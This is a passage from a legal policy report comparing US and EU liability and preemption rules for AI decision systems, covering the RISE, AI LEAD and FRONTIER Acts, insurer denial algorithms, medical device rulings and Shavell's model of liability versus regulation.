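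The product directive does little for people who lose money or suffer discrimination, although the industry groups were right that the two laws overlapped for physical injuries. The proposal might not have helped Keller recover much for her lost benefit either. She would still have had to prove fault, which the proposal left national law to define, and Germany's general negligence rule does not normally cover purely financial loss. Frattone adds that the proposal's preamble excluded harm caused by a human assessment, even if AI had supplied a recommendation, but thinks courts could have narrowed this exclusion by following the SCHUFA ruling. A study for the European Parliament recommended a broader regulation on liability for all software, which could also have covered a simple program that mixes up two people's records.

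## Proposed US safe harbours and preemption rules for AI

The European directive does not let member states exempt AI companies from claims under it. Congress is considering one bill that would grant such an exemption, another that would let people sue AI developers under federal law, and several proposals to displace state AI laws. None had become law by early December 2026. Most of the proposals to displace state law target statutes written for AI and would probably not affect ordinary injury suits. Some state AI laws excuse a company because another regulator already supervises it.

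### The RISE Act's immunity for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from liability for errors their products make while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them to serve a client. A company that sells someone else's program under its own brand would also count as a developer.

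To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, tests, results and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those users cannot see. The developer could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave written reasons. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures.

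In return, the client would lose negligence and product liability claims against the developer over the error. She could still sue the developer for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and sue the professional for malpractice. She would not have to go to an agency first. No agency would check the documents either, so a judge would have to decide after the injury whether they were good enough.

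Suppose an AI program with 510(k) clearance misses a patient's tumour, and its maker had disclosed that it trained the program on few images of dense breast tissue. Under *Lohr*, the patient can still argue that the maker should have used more of these images. The RISE Act would bar that claim and leave her only a claim against the radiologist. If a jury found that a careful radiologist would also have trusted the program, she would recover nothing. Many states already hold that a drugmaker satisfies its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, but that doctrine does not usually excuse a defective design.

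Supporters argue that unclear liability discourages professionals and developers from using AI where it would help. A program that finds more tumours than radiologists alone will still miss some, and its maker might withdraw it if every miss could lead to a lawsuit. Lummis said in her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and stressed professionals' duty to check the software's output. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called the bill the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield with a disclosure requirement. Published test results could also benefit patients who never sue, by helping hospitals choose better products.

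A developer has to report only the limitations it knows about, so one that never tested its program on dense tissue may have nothing to report. The bill partly addresses this gap by requiring a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, but that does little if no peer runs the test either. A developer that discovers a serious new failure has 30 days to update its documents. If it learned of one on 1 March and stayed silent, a patient harmed on 10 April could defeat the immunity by proving that the missing update caused her injury. A patient harmed on 20 March could not use the delay, because the 30 days would not have passed.

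The bill would probably not protect the makers of the programs in the insurance cases. It applies when a client engages a professional and relies on the professional's advice, but Keller did not engage the doctor who reviewed her claim for the insurer. The professional must also exercise independent judgment, which would be hard to show for a doctor who approved a denial in 1.2 seconds.

The RISE Act leaves other immunities in place, so the maker of a device with premarket approval could publish nothing, lose the new protection and still rely on *Riegel*. The bill therefore gives such companies little reason to disclose. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026.

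### The AI LEAD Act's federal claim

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took the opposite approach in September 2025. Their *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care.

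The bill defines AI broadly enough to include fixed rules, so it could apply to Cigna's code-matching system or to MCAS. It also covers financial and reputational injury, which the European directive leaves out. This breadth would help someone whose benefits a program wrongly stopped. But it could also expose the maker of ordinary scheduling software to a federal lawsuit over lost money. The fear of over-deterrence seems more reasonable there than for software that flies aircraft.

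A court could consider the developer's compliance with safety rules and still find the product defective. If the product violated a safety rule, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addressed. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under it.

Companies that use AI without developing it, which the bill calls deployers, would get much more protection. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case at its request, provided the developer was a party and able to pay. Keller could sue the company that made the nursing forecast, but her insurer could leave the case if it had used the program as intended. If the developer had sold the program only for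 planning care and the insurer had used it to cut off payment, she could argue that this was intentional misuse.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states provide stronger protection, so ordinary state claims would generally survive alongside the new federal one. The bill does not address how the federal claim would fit with *Riegel*, ERISA or the Medicare statute. The preemption clauses at issue displace state law, so they should not by themselves block a federal claim. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court let one juice company sue another under a federal law on misleading advertising, even though the FDA regulated the label. A patient could use that reasoning to argue that premarket approval does not bar a claim under the AI LEAD Act.

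ERISA might be a harder obstacle, because an insurer would argue that Congress meant the statute's list of remedies for denied benefits to be complete. But ERISA also provides that it does not impair other federal laws, which would help the patient. In a Medicare case, the patient might still have to finish her appeals if a court found her claim intertwined with benefits. If Congress wants the new claim to cover these injuries, it would be safer to say so in the text.

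Durbin said in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that lawsuits would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind". The Transparency Coalition argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that the law already holds makers of car brakes and aspirin responsible and should treat AI the same way. Hailey Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, supported the bill because it would help families of children harmed by AI products.

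The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg argues in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. A developer cannot redesign a product it has already sold, so the provision would compensate more victims without making those products safer. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026.

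### From a ban on state AI laws to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. A paper from the Senate Commerce Committee warned that a ban on "regulating" AI would also block wrongful-death and misdiagnosis suits, because the Supreme Court treats common-law liability as a form of regulation. That reading was open to dispute because the House text covered any "law or regulation", a phrase the Court had read in *Sprietsma* as not covering injury suits. But a defendant would have raised the argument, and the proposal did not clearly rule it out. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

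President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a bill displacing many of them. The bill was to leave in place state laws on matters such as child safety and governments' own use of AI, but the order did not mention injury suits. An executive order cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress, so Keller's claims are unaffected.

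In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, generally applicable laws and rules on how people use AI. Plaintiffs could therefore still have brought ordinary negligence suits.

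Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he pointed out that no earlier preemption statute used the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict which state laws would be preempted. He would have accepted narrower preemption, with federal rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports replacing state rules on the same subjects.

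Obernolte and Trahan moved towards that exchange in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest would also have to hire independent evaluators. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of them, or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names recent laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets.

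The saving clause preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", as well as state laws on AI use and child protection. Negligence law should qualify. If an attacker used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family could sue the developer for releasing the model with weak safeguards, since that claim concerns none of the three areas. If the family argued that the developer should have published its test results, the developer might reply that a verdict would impose a disclosure "requirement".

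In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court treated a general duty of care as a requirement for a device once a court applied it to that device. The FRONTIER Act's saving clause is a good answer to this reasoning, because a duty that binds everyone does not target AI developers. But unlike the June draft, the clause does not name common-law remedies. *Geier* also shows that a saving clause may not defeat an argument that a verdict conflicts with a specific federal choice. Restoring the mention of common-law remedies would help against the *Riegel* argument but might not defeat the conflict argument.

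The preemption clause also protects any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties that would replace state law apply only to developers above the computing threshold. The maker of a smaller model that could help someone design a pathogen might therefore have no duty under federal or state AI law to report catastrophic risks. Ordinary lawsuits after the harm would then become more important, although few small companies could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

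LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that this bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text. The bill's effect on injured people would depend on whether they could sue for a breach of the new duty and whether states could still require more care.

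### The arguments over uniform rules

Supporters of federal preemption say a model built in one state affects people in every state. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan's argument that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". A Lawfare article adds that a developer does not train a separate model for each state, so one state's training rules can change the product everywhere. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters backed a clear national standard over a "fifty-state patchwork".

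This argument applies more strongly to rules about training than to damages. A developer can pay damages to a family in Ohio without building a separate model for that state. Repeated verdicts would still push the developer to change the product for everyone, but companies that sell cars or medicines nationally already face the same pressure.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a compromise in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Congress would pause state AI statutes for a few years but leave common-law liability in force. Ball argues that courts can already apply ordinary liability to AI, whereas the federal statute Section 230 has long shielded websites from many claims over what their users post. The compromise would preserve Keller's claim over a missed tumour but would not restore her claim over an employer's health plan, which ERISA had already displaced.

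### Immunity for the companies that evaluate models

The FRONTIER Act would give broad immunity to the evaluators that AI developers hire, but no general immunity to the developers themselves. An evaluator that held a federal licence when it assessed a model could not be sued over losses from a catastrophic risk in that model. Roughly, the bill treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

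The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the federal law that shields makers of emergency vaccines. The victim would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases, and could not demand documents until the evaluator had had a chance to seek dismissal. An evaluator that had followed its obligations and the regulator's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct "as a matter of law", so compliance would be a complete defence. Businesses that suffered only financial losses could not use the exception.

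An evaluator might earn a few million dollars for reviewing a model that could cause billions in damage, so without legal protection it might refuse the work or be unable to get insurance. But Bullock warns that developers prefer undemanding auditors, and that under the Illinois law only the uncertain prospect of a later lawsuit discourages developers from hiring them. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers exposed to such lawsuits but protect evaluators from nearly all of them. It would rely mainly on the Commerce Department to keep evaluators careful by revoking the licences of poor ones. If the immunity covered only ordinary carelessness, evaluators that ignored obvious dangers could still be sued.

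### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given to congressional offices. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft's preemption of state AI laws broadly similar to the FRONTIER Act's. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on the ground that it posed a catastrophic risk.

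Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and favours the states where its wording is unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, argued that the draft probably made a court order to halt a model harder to get than under existing law. Both statements could be accurate, because a person injured by a model could still claim damages even if a court could not halt the model to prevent further injuries. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that the draft would displace state safety laws without letting federal regulators strengthen the rules as the technology changed.

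*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's defence, which cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as examples of federal preemption. The two examples affect injured people in nearly opposite ways. *Silkwood* allowed even punitive damages against a nuclear company, while *Riegel* bars most claims over an approved device. The nuclear example is the better model for what Cimino called "scalpel-like" preemption.

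Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" Anthropic had said should be required in exchange for preemption. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the text. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the document and his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

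The texts published so far would affect an injured person's claim against a developer as follows:

| Text | Ordinary injury claims | What it expressly preserves |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Mostly barred for professional use, if the developer disclosed | Claims for fraud and use outside professional work |
| AI LEAD Act | Kept, with a federal claim added | Stronger state protections |
| Great American AI Act draft | Kept | Common-law remedies |
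| FRONTIER Act | Probably kept | General laws that do not target AI developers |
| Anthropic's draft | Damages kept, by the company's account | State common law on liability |

### Defences for following a risk framework

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct.

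Under the Texas law, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including user feedback and adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for identifying, measuring and managing risks, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Complying with a framework is not enough by itself, because the company must also have found the violation. This gives it a reason to look for problems, which the RISE Act's focus on known limitations does not.

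The defence applies only to cases brought by the attorney general. A Texan injured by an AI product can still sue under general tort law, and in a negligence suit the company could offer its use of the NIST framework as evidence of care.

Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, was more demanding and required developers and users of AI that made important decisions about jobs, housing, health care or insurance to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that found and corrected a violation had a defence if it otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. The act confined this defence to suits by the attorney general and expressly preserved every other legal claim, a provision that is a good model for a saving clause.

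### How a carve-out carries a sector shield into an AI law

The Colorado act also exempted systems that a federal agency had "approved, authorized, certified, cleared" or developed, and gave the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as examples. Suppose a hospital uses a program with 510(k) clearance to decide which patients need another scan, and it wrongly passes over older women like Keller. Under *Lohr*, she could still sue the manufacturer. The Colorado exemption would have removed the act's duties on discrimination because of the same clearance, even though the FDA may never have examined the program for discrimination.

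If the program had premarket approval, *Riegel* would bar most of her claims against the manufacturer, and the exemption would keep the state's attorney general from enforcing the AI law against it. Apart from any of her claims that survived, only the FDA could then act against the manufacturer.

A different exemption treated any insurer "subject to" Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of data and algorithms as fully compliant with the AI Act, along with the developer of its software. The insurer qualified even if it broke the 2021 law. In that case the insurance commissioner could act, but the attorney general could not use the AI Act. The 2021 law targets unfair discrimination, so it would not help a patient who complained that a forecast had ignored her condition.

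Texas law also distinguishes between being subject to regulation and complying with it, perhaps unintentionally. Its ban on discriminatory AI does not apply to insurers that are subject to the state's laws on unfair insurance practices, whereas a federally insured bank counts as complying with the ban only if it complies with banking laws.

A sector regulator often knows the business better than an attorney general, and a company should not have to file two reports on the same test. These reasons justify a carve-out only if the sector regulator deals with the same risk. Colorado's provision for banks came closer to meeting this condition, because it required the banking rules to be at least substantially equivalent to the state's AI Act and to make banks audit their systems for discrimination. A carve-out would be safer still if companies that broke the sector rule lost the carve-out.

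Colorado's original carve-outs never took effect. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions. That law is due to take effect in January 2027.

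## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The same mistake by an AI decision system can entitle an injured person to full damages, a small refund or nothing, depending on which statute governs the business that used the system. The table compares the main regimes on the five questions and shows who else can enforce the rules. It omits De Novo devices because the Supreme Court has not decided whether to treat them like approved devices or cleared ones.

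| Regime | Who hears the case first | Which law applies | Standard of conduct | Remedy | Does compliance excuse? | Who else enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Medicare appeals, unless a court waives them | Federal, except some contract claims | Federal coverage rules and the plan's promises | The benefit, perhaps part of the premium | Seldom an issue | CMS |
| Employer health plans | The plan's own appeal, with exceptions | ERISA | Plan terms and fiduciary duties | The benefit or an injunction | Seldom an issue | Labor Department; states, for insured plans |
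| Devices with premarket approval | A court | State law only where it matches federal law | What the FDA approved | Full damages, if a parallel claim succeeds | Yes, for approved features | FDA |
| Devices with 510(k) clearance | A court | Mostly state law | Reasonable care and safe design | Full damages | No | FDA |
| Aircraft design | A court | State or federal, depending on the circuit | State duty of care or FAA standards | Full damages, but less for deaths at sea | Courts disagree | FAA, Justice Department |
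| Air fares and services | A court | State contract law, within limits | The airline's own terms | Loss from the broken promise | Seldom an issue | Transportation Department |
| EU product liability | A court | National law based on the directive | The safety people may expect | Compensation for injury, property and personal data | Only if the law required the defect | National safety regulators |

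Compliance is rarely an issue where federal law has displaced the duty of care, because the company no longer owes that duty.

### Promises, regulatory review and damages

In Medicare Advantage and air travel, the claims most likely to survive are based on something the company chose to put in writing. A duty of care would bind every company in the state, which Congress wanted to prevent in both industries.

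The pattern has exceptions. ERISA bars a member's state contract claim for benefits as well as her negligence claim, so Cigna's members can rely on its alleged promise that a medical director would make the decision only in a claim under ERISA itself. When the surgery centre sued over Aetna's phone call, its claim about a broken promise failed, though its claim about a careless statement survived. The Ninth Circuit's strict reading of the Medicare clause may also defeat contract claims like those against UnitedHealth and Humana.

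Even where a promise survives, it is a poor substitute for a duty of care, because the company can delete it and a customer who broke a hip may recover only part of her premium.

The strength of a liability shield doesn't reliably reflect how closely a regulator has checked the product or decision. For medical devices, premarket approval combines a deep review with strong protection, and 510(k) clearance combines a lighter review with little protection. But the FAA reviews an airliner in great detail, and a state jury in Philadelphia can still find the design careless. Protection can also exist without review. States may not regulate domestic air fares, even though no agency approves them, and no agency examines an employer plan's refusal to cover treatment before the patient goes without it. These differences come from what Congress wrote and why, so the argument that preemption is fair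 because an expert has already examined the risk applies to few of these regimes.

Some rules end the claim, as *Riegel* does for an approved design and GARA does for an old aircraft. Others, such as ERISA and the Death on the High Seas Act, let the claim continue but bar most of the damages. A plaintiff with small damages can still demand documents and obtain a ruling on whether the company broke the rules. However, few lawyers would take an $8,400 dispute that needs a software expert, even though ERISA lets the judge award attorney's fees.

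### Proving that a system made the decision

A victim may also lose because she cannot show that software was involved. Three patients lost their main claims against Cigna because they had no evidence that PxDx had handled their bills. A passenger cannot see why her fare rose, and a hospital's records may not show which version of a program analyzed a scan. This obstacle would remain even if Congress repealed every preemption clause.

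The rules that require employer plans to explain a denial help less than they should. For example, the US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) against UMR, which administers self-funded plans, alleges that UMR's notices to emergency-room patients gave only a stock sentence, such as "The plan excludes benefits for this treatment."

According to the complaint, UMR denied these claims because no diagnosis code matched its lists, and it used those lists for about 371 plans without showing them to the employers. A patient with one denial letter could hardly have discovered this. The alleged violation would be the same whether a clerk or a program checked the lists.

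### Penalties, whistleblowers and attorneys general

Regulators can investigate without proving that one patient's claim went through a particular system. In the UMR case, for example, the department alleged that UMR had denied every claim for a urine drug test for three years. UMR then began paying for tests in emergency settings, allegedly because it had found that patients won 98% of their appeals over emergency-room tests.

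In February 2025 the US Department of Labor asked the court to approve a settlement of at least $20.25 million. Its *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) sets out a basic payment of $68.85 for each drug-test claim and up to $103.27 more for patients who send in documents. UMR also agreed to reprocess many of the emergency claims and said it no longer used either policy. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025) adds that UMR would pay a penalty of 10% of the total. The payments would come almost ten years after the alleged practice began and include no damages for anyone who became ill.

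CMS has imposed much smaller sums on Medicare plans. Its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* puts 2025 penalties at $1.54 million across 14 enforcement actions. Insurers denied about 4 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, by KFF's count, so a year of fines comes to less than 40 cents per denial. The American Hospital Association reports that the penalties came mainly from failures over patients' cost-sharing and payments, not denials. But CMS also found plans making coverage decisions without all of the patient's information, which is close to what the nH Predict patients allege.

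One year may not be representative, and CMS's *2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* describes 2025 as "not a typical audit year". Healthcare Dive (2025) counted more than $3 million in fines in the first four months of that year, compared with less than $2 million from 2021 through 2024. The two counts for 2025 do not match, perhaps because they assign fines to different years. Either total is tiny for an industry of this size, although CMS can impose stronger sanctions than fines.

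The False Claims Act offers larger sums. It lets the federal government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, recover money obtained from the government through false claims. *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, reports that settlements and judgments under the act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, including more than $5.7 billion from health care.

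The False Claims Act is poorly suited to wrongful denials, because the government usually loses money when someone approves too much. In *SW Challenger, LLC v. eviCore Healthcare MSI, LLC*, former employees of eviCore, which reviewed treatment requests for insurers, alleged that it automatically approved hundreds of procedures a day, sometimes using AI, while collecting fees for reviews it had not properly done (Georgetown Law's case page). An appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in 2023 (Bloomberg Law's *EviCore Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid to Revive Medicare Fraud Suit* (2023)). Aetna's $117.7 million settlement in March 2026 also concerned money paid out by Medicare, in that case because of inaccurate diagnosis codes (Law360's *Aetna Settles FCA Allegations Over Medicare Advantage Diagnosis Codes For $117.7M* (2026)).

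Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each member, so a whistleblower could instead argue that the insurer keeps money it should have spent when it wrongly refuses care. Snell & Wilmer calls such theories "largely untested" for AI coverage decisions. Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* lists barriers to patient access and defective medical devices among federal enforcers' priorities, so enforcers may become more interested in these cases. A successful suit would pay the government and the whistleblower, not the patient, and the False Claims Act does not protect the money in a private employer's health plan.

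State attorneys general can demand records before they sue, which makes a case easier to prove. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over allegedly misleading claims about the accuracy of its software, which summarises patients' records for hospitals. But attorneys general who enforce state law face the same preemption clauses as private plaintiffs, which is why the Texas attorney general lost the *Morales* case over airline advertising. State enforcement is therefore most useful where state law still applies and victims lack money or evidence, as with cleared medical software or California's rules for insured health plans.

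### Which of these are accountability gaps

An accountability gap exists only when someone has broken a rule, the remedy is inadequate and enforcement is ineffective. Suppose the FDA approves the alarm threshold of a program that reads mammograms after weighing missed cancers against false alarms, and the manufacturer complies with the approval. A woman whose cancer the program misses may receive nothing, but the company has broken no federal rule, so this is not an accountability gap. Her loss is still a reason to reconsider the rule or create a compensation fund. Blaise Cannon's death is not a proven example either, because nobody established that his insurer was wrong to refuse the inhaler.

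The label fits the nH Predict cases better, if the allegations are true. Federal rules forbid an insurer to end care solely on the basis of a forecast. A patient injured as a result probably cannot recover for the injury, and judging by the available record of fines, insurers have little reason to fear CMS. For an employer plan, whether the label fits depends on the harm. The Labor Department can get unpaid bills reimbursed, as it did with UMR, so a wrongly denied blood test need not leave a gap. A wrongful denial that kills someone usually leaves one, because no one can obtain damages for the death and reimbursing the benefit deters very little.

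Gaps can also arise with approved devices. If a manufacturer hides reports of missed tumours from the FDA, a court that follows *Mink* may not let the patient sue over the concealment, and the agency may never find out about the reports.

The label does not fit the Boeing crashes well. The families of the Ethiopian victims could recover substantial compensation, and the FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. The Lion Air families had less generous rights, which is unfair, but they still had a remedy. It is too early to say whether the label fits air fares, since nobody has proved that an airline set a fare from a customer's personal data.

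### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when each method controls risk best in two papers that journals published in 1984. In an earlier version of one, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), he identified four considerations:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
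- whether victims would sue
- what each method costs to administer

In the other, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), he worked out the effect of the first three. In his model, a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident causing harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

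A company facing only liability minimises a different sum, *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the company's assets. It spends too little on care if it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full. A regulator avoids that problem by requiring care in advance, but it does not know how much harm each company could do. It therefore has to set one standard based on the average harm, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others.

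In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and each extra $10 of care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63%. Liability is strong if victims sue 90% of the time and companies have $80,000 in assets. It is weak if victims sue half the time and companies have $60,000. His assumptions give the following spending on care:

| | Company that could cause $10,000 of harm | Company that could cause $100,000 of harm |
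|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $69 | $92 |
| Regulation alone | $86 | $86 |
| Strong liability alone | $68 | $89 |
| Strong liability with regulation | $70 | $89 |
| Weak liability alone | $62 | $80 |
| Weak liability with regulation | $86 | $86 |

With strong liability, the regulator can lower its standard from $86 to $70, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the standard requires. With weak liability, the regulator has to keep the standard at $86, and lawsuits have no additional effect.

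Preemption is most harmful if it removes liability after the regulator has set a low standard in the expectation that liability would supplement it. The most dangerous company could then cut its spending from $89 to $70, and its chance of causing an accident would rise from about 1 in 7,200 to 1 in 1,100. This is a reason not to treat the FAA's "minimum standards" as a ceiling. Congress can sensibly bar lawsuits only if the agency sets its standard high enough to control the risk without them.

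A legal limit on damages has the same effect in the model as low assets. If an insurer under ERISA wrongly refuses $8,400 of nursing care and the patient suffers a $300,000 injury, the insurer risks paying at most $8,400, apart from legal fees. It has little financial reason to consider the rest of the harm, however rich it is.

The model supports different mixes of regulation and liability for different decisions. The family of someone killed in a plane crash knows that something went wrong and has good reason to sue, so liability can do much to control that risk. Few people will sue over a $100 blood test or discover that a program misses one tumour in ten, so those risks need a regulator. Most serious injuries from medical software call for both regulation and liability, because the FDA has technical expertise while the manufacturer learns more about the product after sale.

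Shavell's model leaves out administrative costs, which are a serious objection to relying on lawsuits. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, time and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Because insurance compensates people far more cheaply, Shavell argues that liability must be justified mainly by the accidents it prevents. His argument is less convincing when the injury comes from an insurer's refusal to pay. The model also assumes that the regulator sets the best standard it can, although Shavell acknowledged that interest groups influence real regulators.

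### The case for displacing state law and Sharkey's test

Besides Justice Scalia's point about what juries see, supporters of displacement argue that a stricter state duty makes companies too cautious if the federal standard already strikes the best balance. *Tort-Agency Partnerships in an Age of Preemption* (Sharkey, 2014) gives another argument for national rules, which is that a state can impose a strict safety rule on a national product and benefit from the added safety while customers elsewhere pay part of the cost. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar, would go further and keep states out of drug warnings and design altogether. According to an abstract in Public Citizen's *Preemption and medical-product liability*, he objects that the most intrusive regulator always wins when federal and state rules overlap.

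Opponents answer that agencies often enforce their rules weakly and that approvals go out of date, as the approval for Lycoming's engine did. A victim whose claim is barred also bears a loss that the company could have spread across all its customers.

Each side is right about some products, so Sharkey would have courts ask the agency which risks it reviewed and whether a lawsuit would disrupt its work, then check that evidence supports the answer. If the agency considered the risk and chose the best available balance, federal law should displace a stricter state duty. If it set only a minimum standard, the claim should usually proceed.

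Her approach also covers claims that a company broke a federal rule. In *Lefaivre v. KV Pharmaceutical* (2011), the manufacturer had already agreed in a settlement with the FDA that its drugs were "adulterated". The Eighth Circuit let a buyer's state claims proceed because deciding them did not require guessing what the agency would have done. If the agency has taken no action, Sharkey wants courts to ask why. In *Ivie v. Kraft Foods* (2013), the FDA had explained that it lacked the resources to define "natural" on food labels, so a lawsuit over the word did not contradict any agency decision.

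Her test, applied to the mammogram program, would depend on whether the FDA knew that the program performed poorly on dense breast tissue. If the agency saw the poor results and accepted them, the patient's design claim should fail. If the manufacturer had never tested dense tissue, the lawsuit could reveal a risk that no regulator had considered. The majority in *Durnell* also stressed a specific agency finding, although it based its decision on the wording of the pesticide statute.

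One objection is that an agency's opinion can change with the administration. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to follow the FDA's new position on drug lawsuits, partly because the agency had reversed a long-held view without a reasoned explanation. An agency may also want to defend its own approval, so the judge has to examine the evidence. The burden on the agency's staff may be modest, as the government told the Supreme Court in a case about generic drugs.

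A more serious limit on Sharkey's test is that judges have to apply the statute Congress wrote. No agency reviews an air fare or an employer plan's refusal in advance, so her test would let many claims over them proceed, but the preemption clauses apply with or without agency review. Her proposal is most useful for devices and aircraft, where judges can consult an agency's file and the law leaves room for argument about preemption.

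### Design choices for an AI liability rule

A new liability rule for AI should normally treat federal safety standards as a floor because, as Shavell's example shows, lawsuits can make the riskiest companies do more than a general standard requires. But juries in two states may disagree about the same program, and a manufacturer may respond by adding needless warnings or withdrawing a useful product. Treating the standards as a ceiling avoids these problems, but the agency must then set a stricter standard and keep it current, which requires staff and money.

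If Congress wants a ceiling, it could protect companies only against claims over risks that the regulator reviewed. An applicant would list the known risks, and the agency would record which ones it had ruled on and what evidence it used. A company would lose protection for a risk if it later learned that the risk was more serious than first thought and failed to report this. Companies would have a reason to disclose problems, but they might also overwhelm the agency with documents, as the Supreme Court feared in *Buckman*. Lawyers would still argue over how broadly to read each finding, such as whether a decision about "accuracy" covers accuracy on dense tissue.

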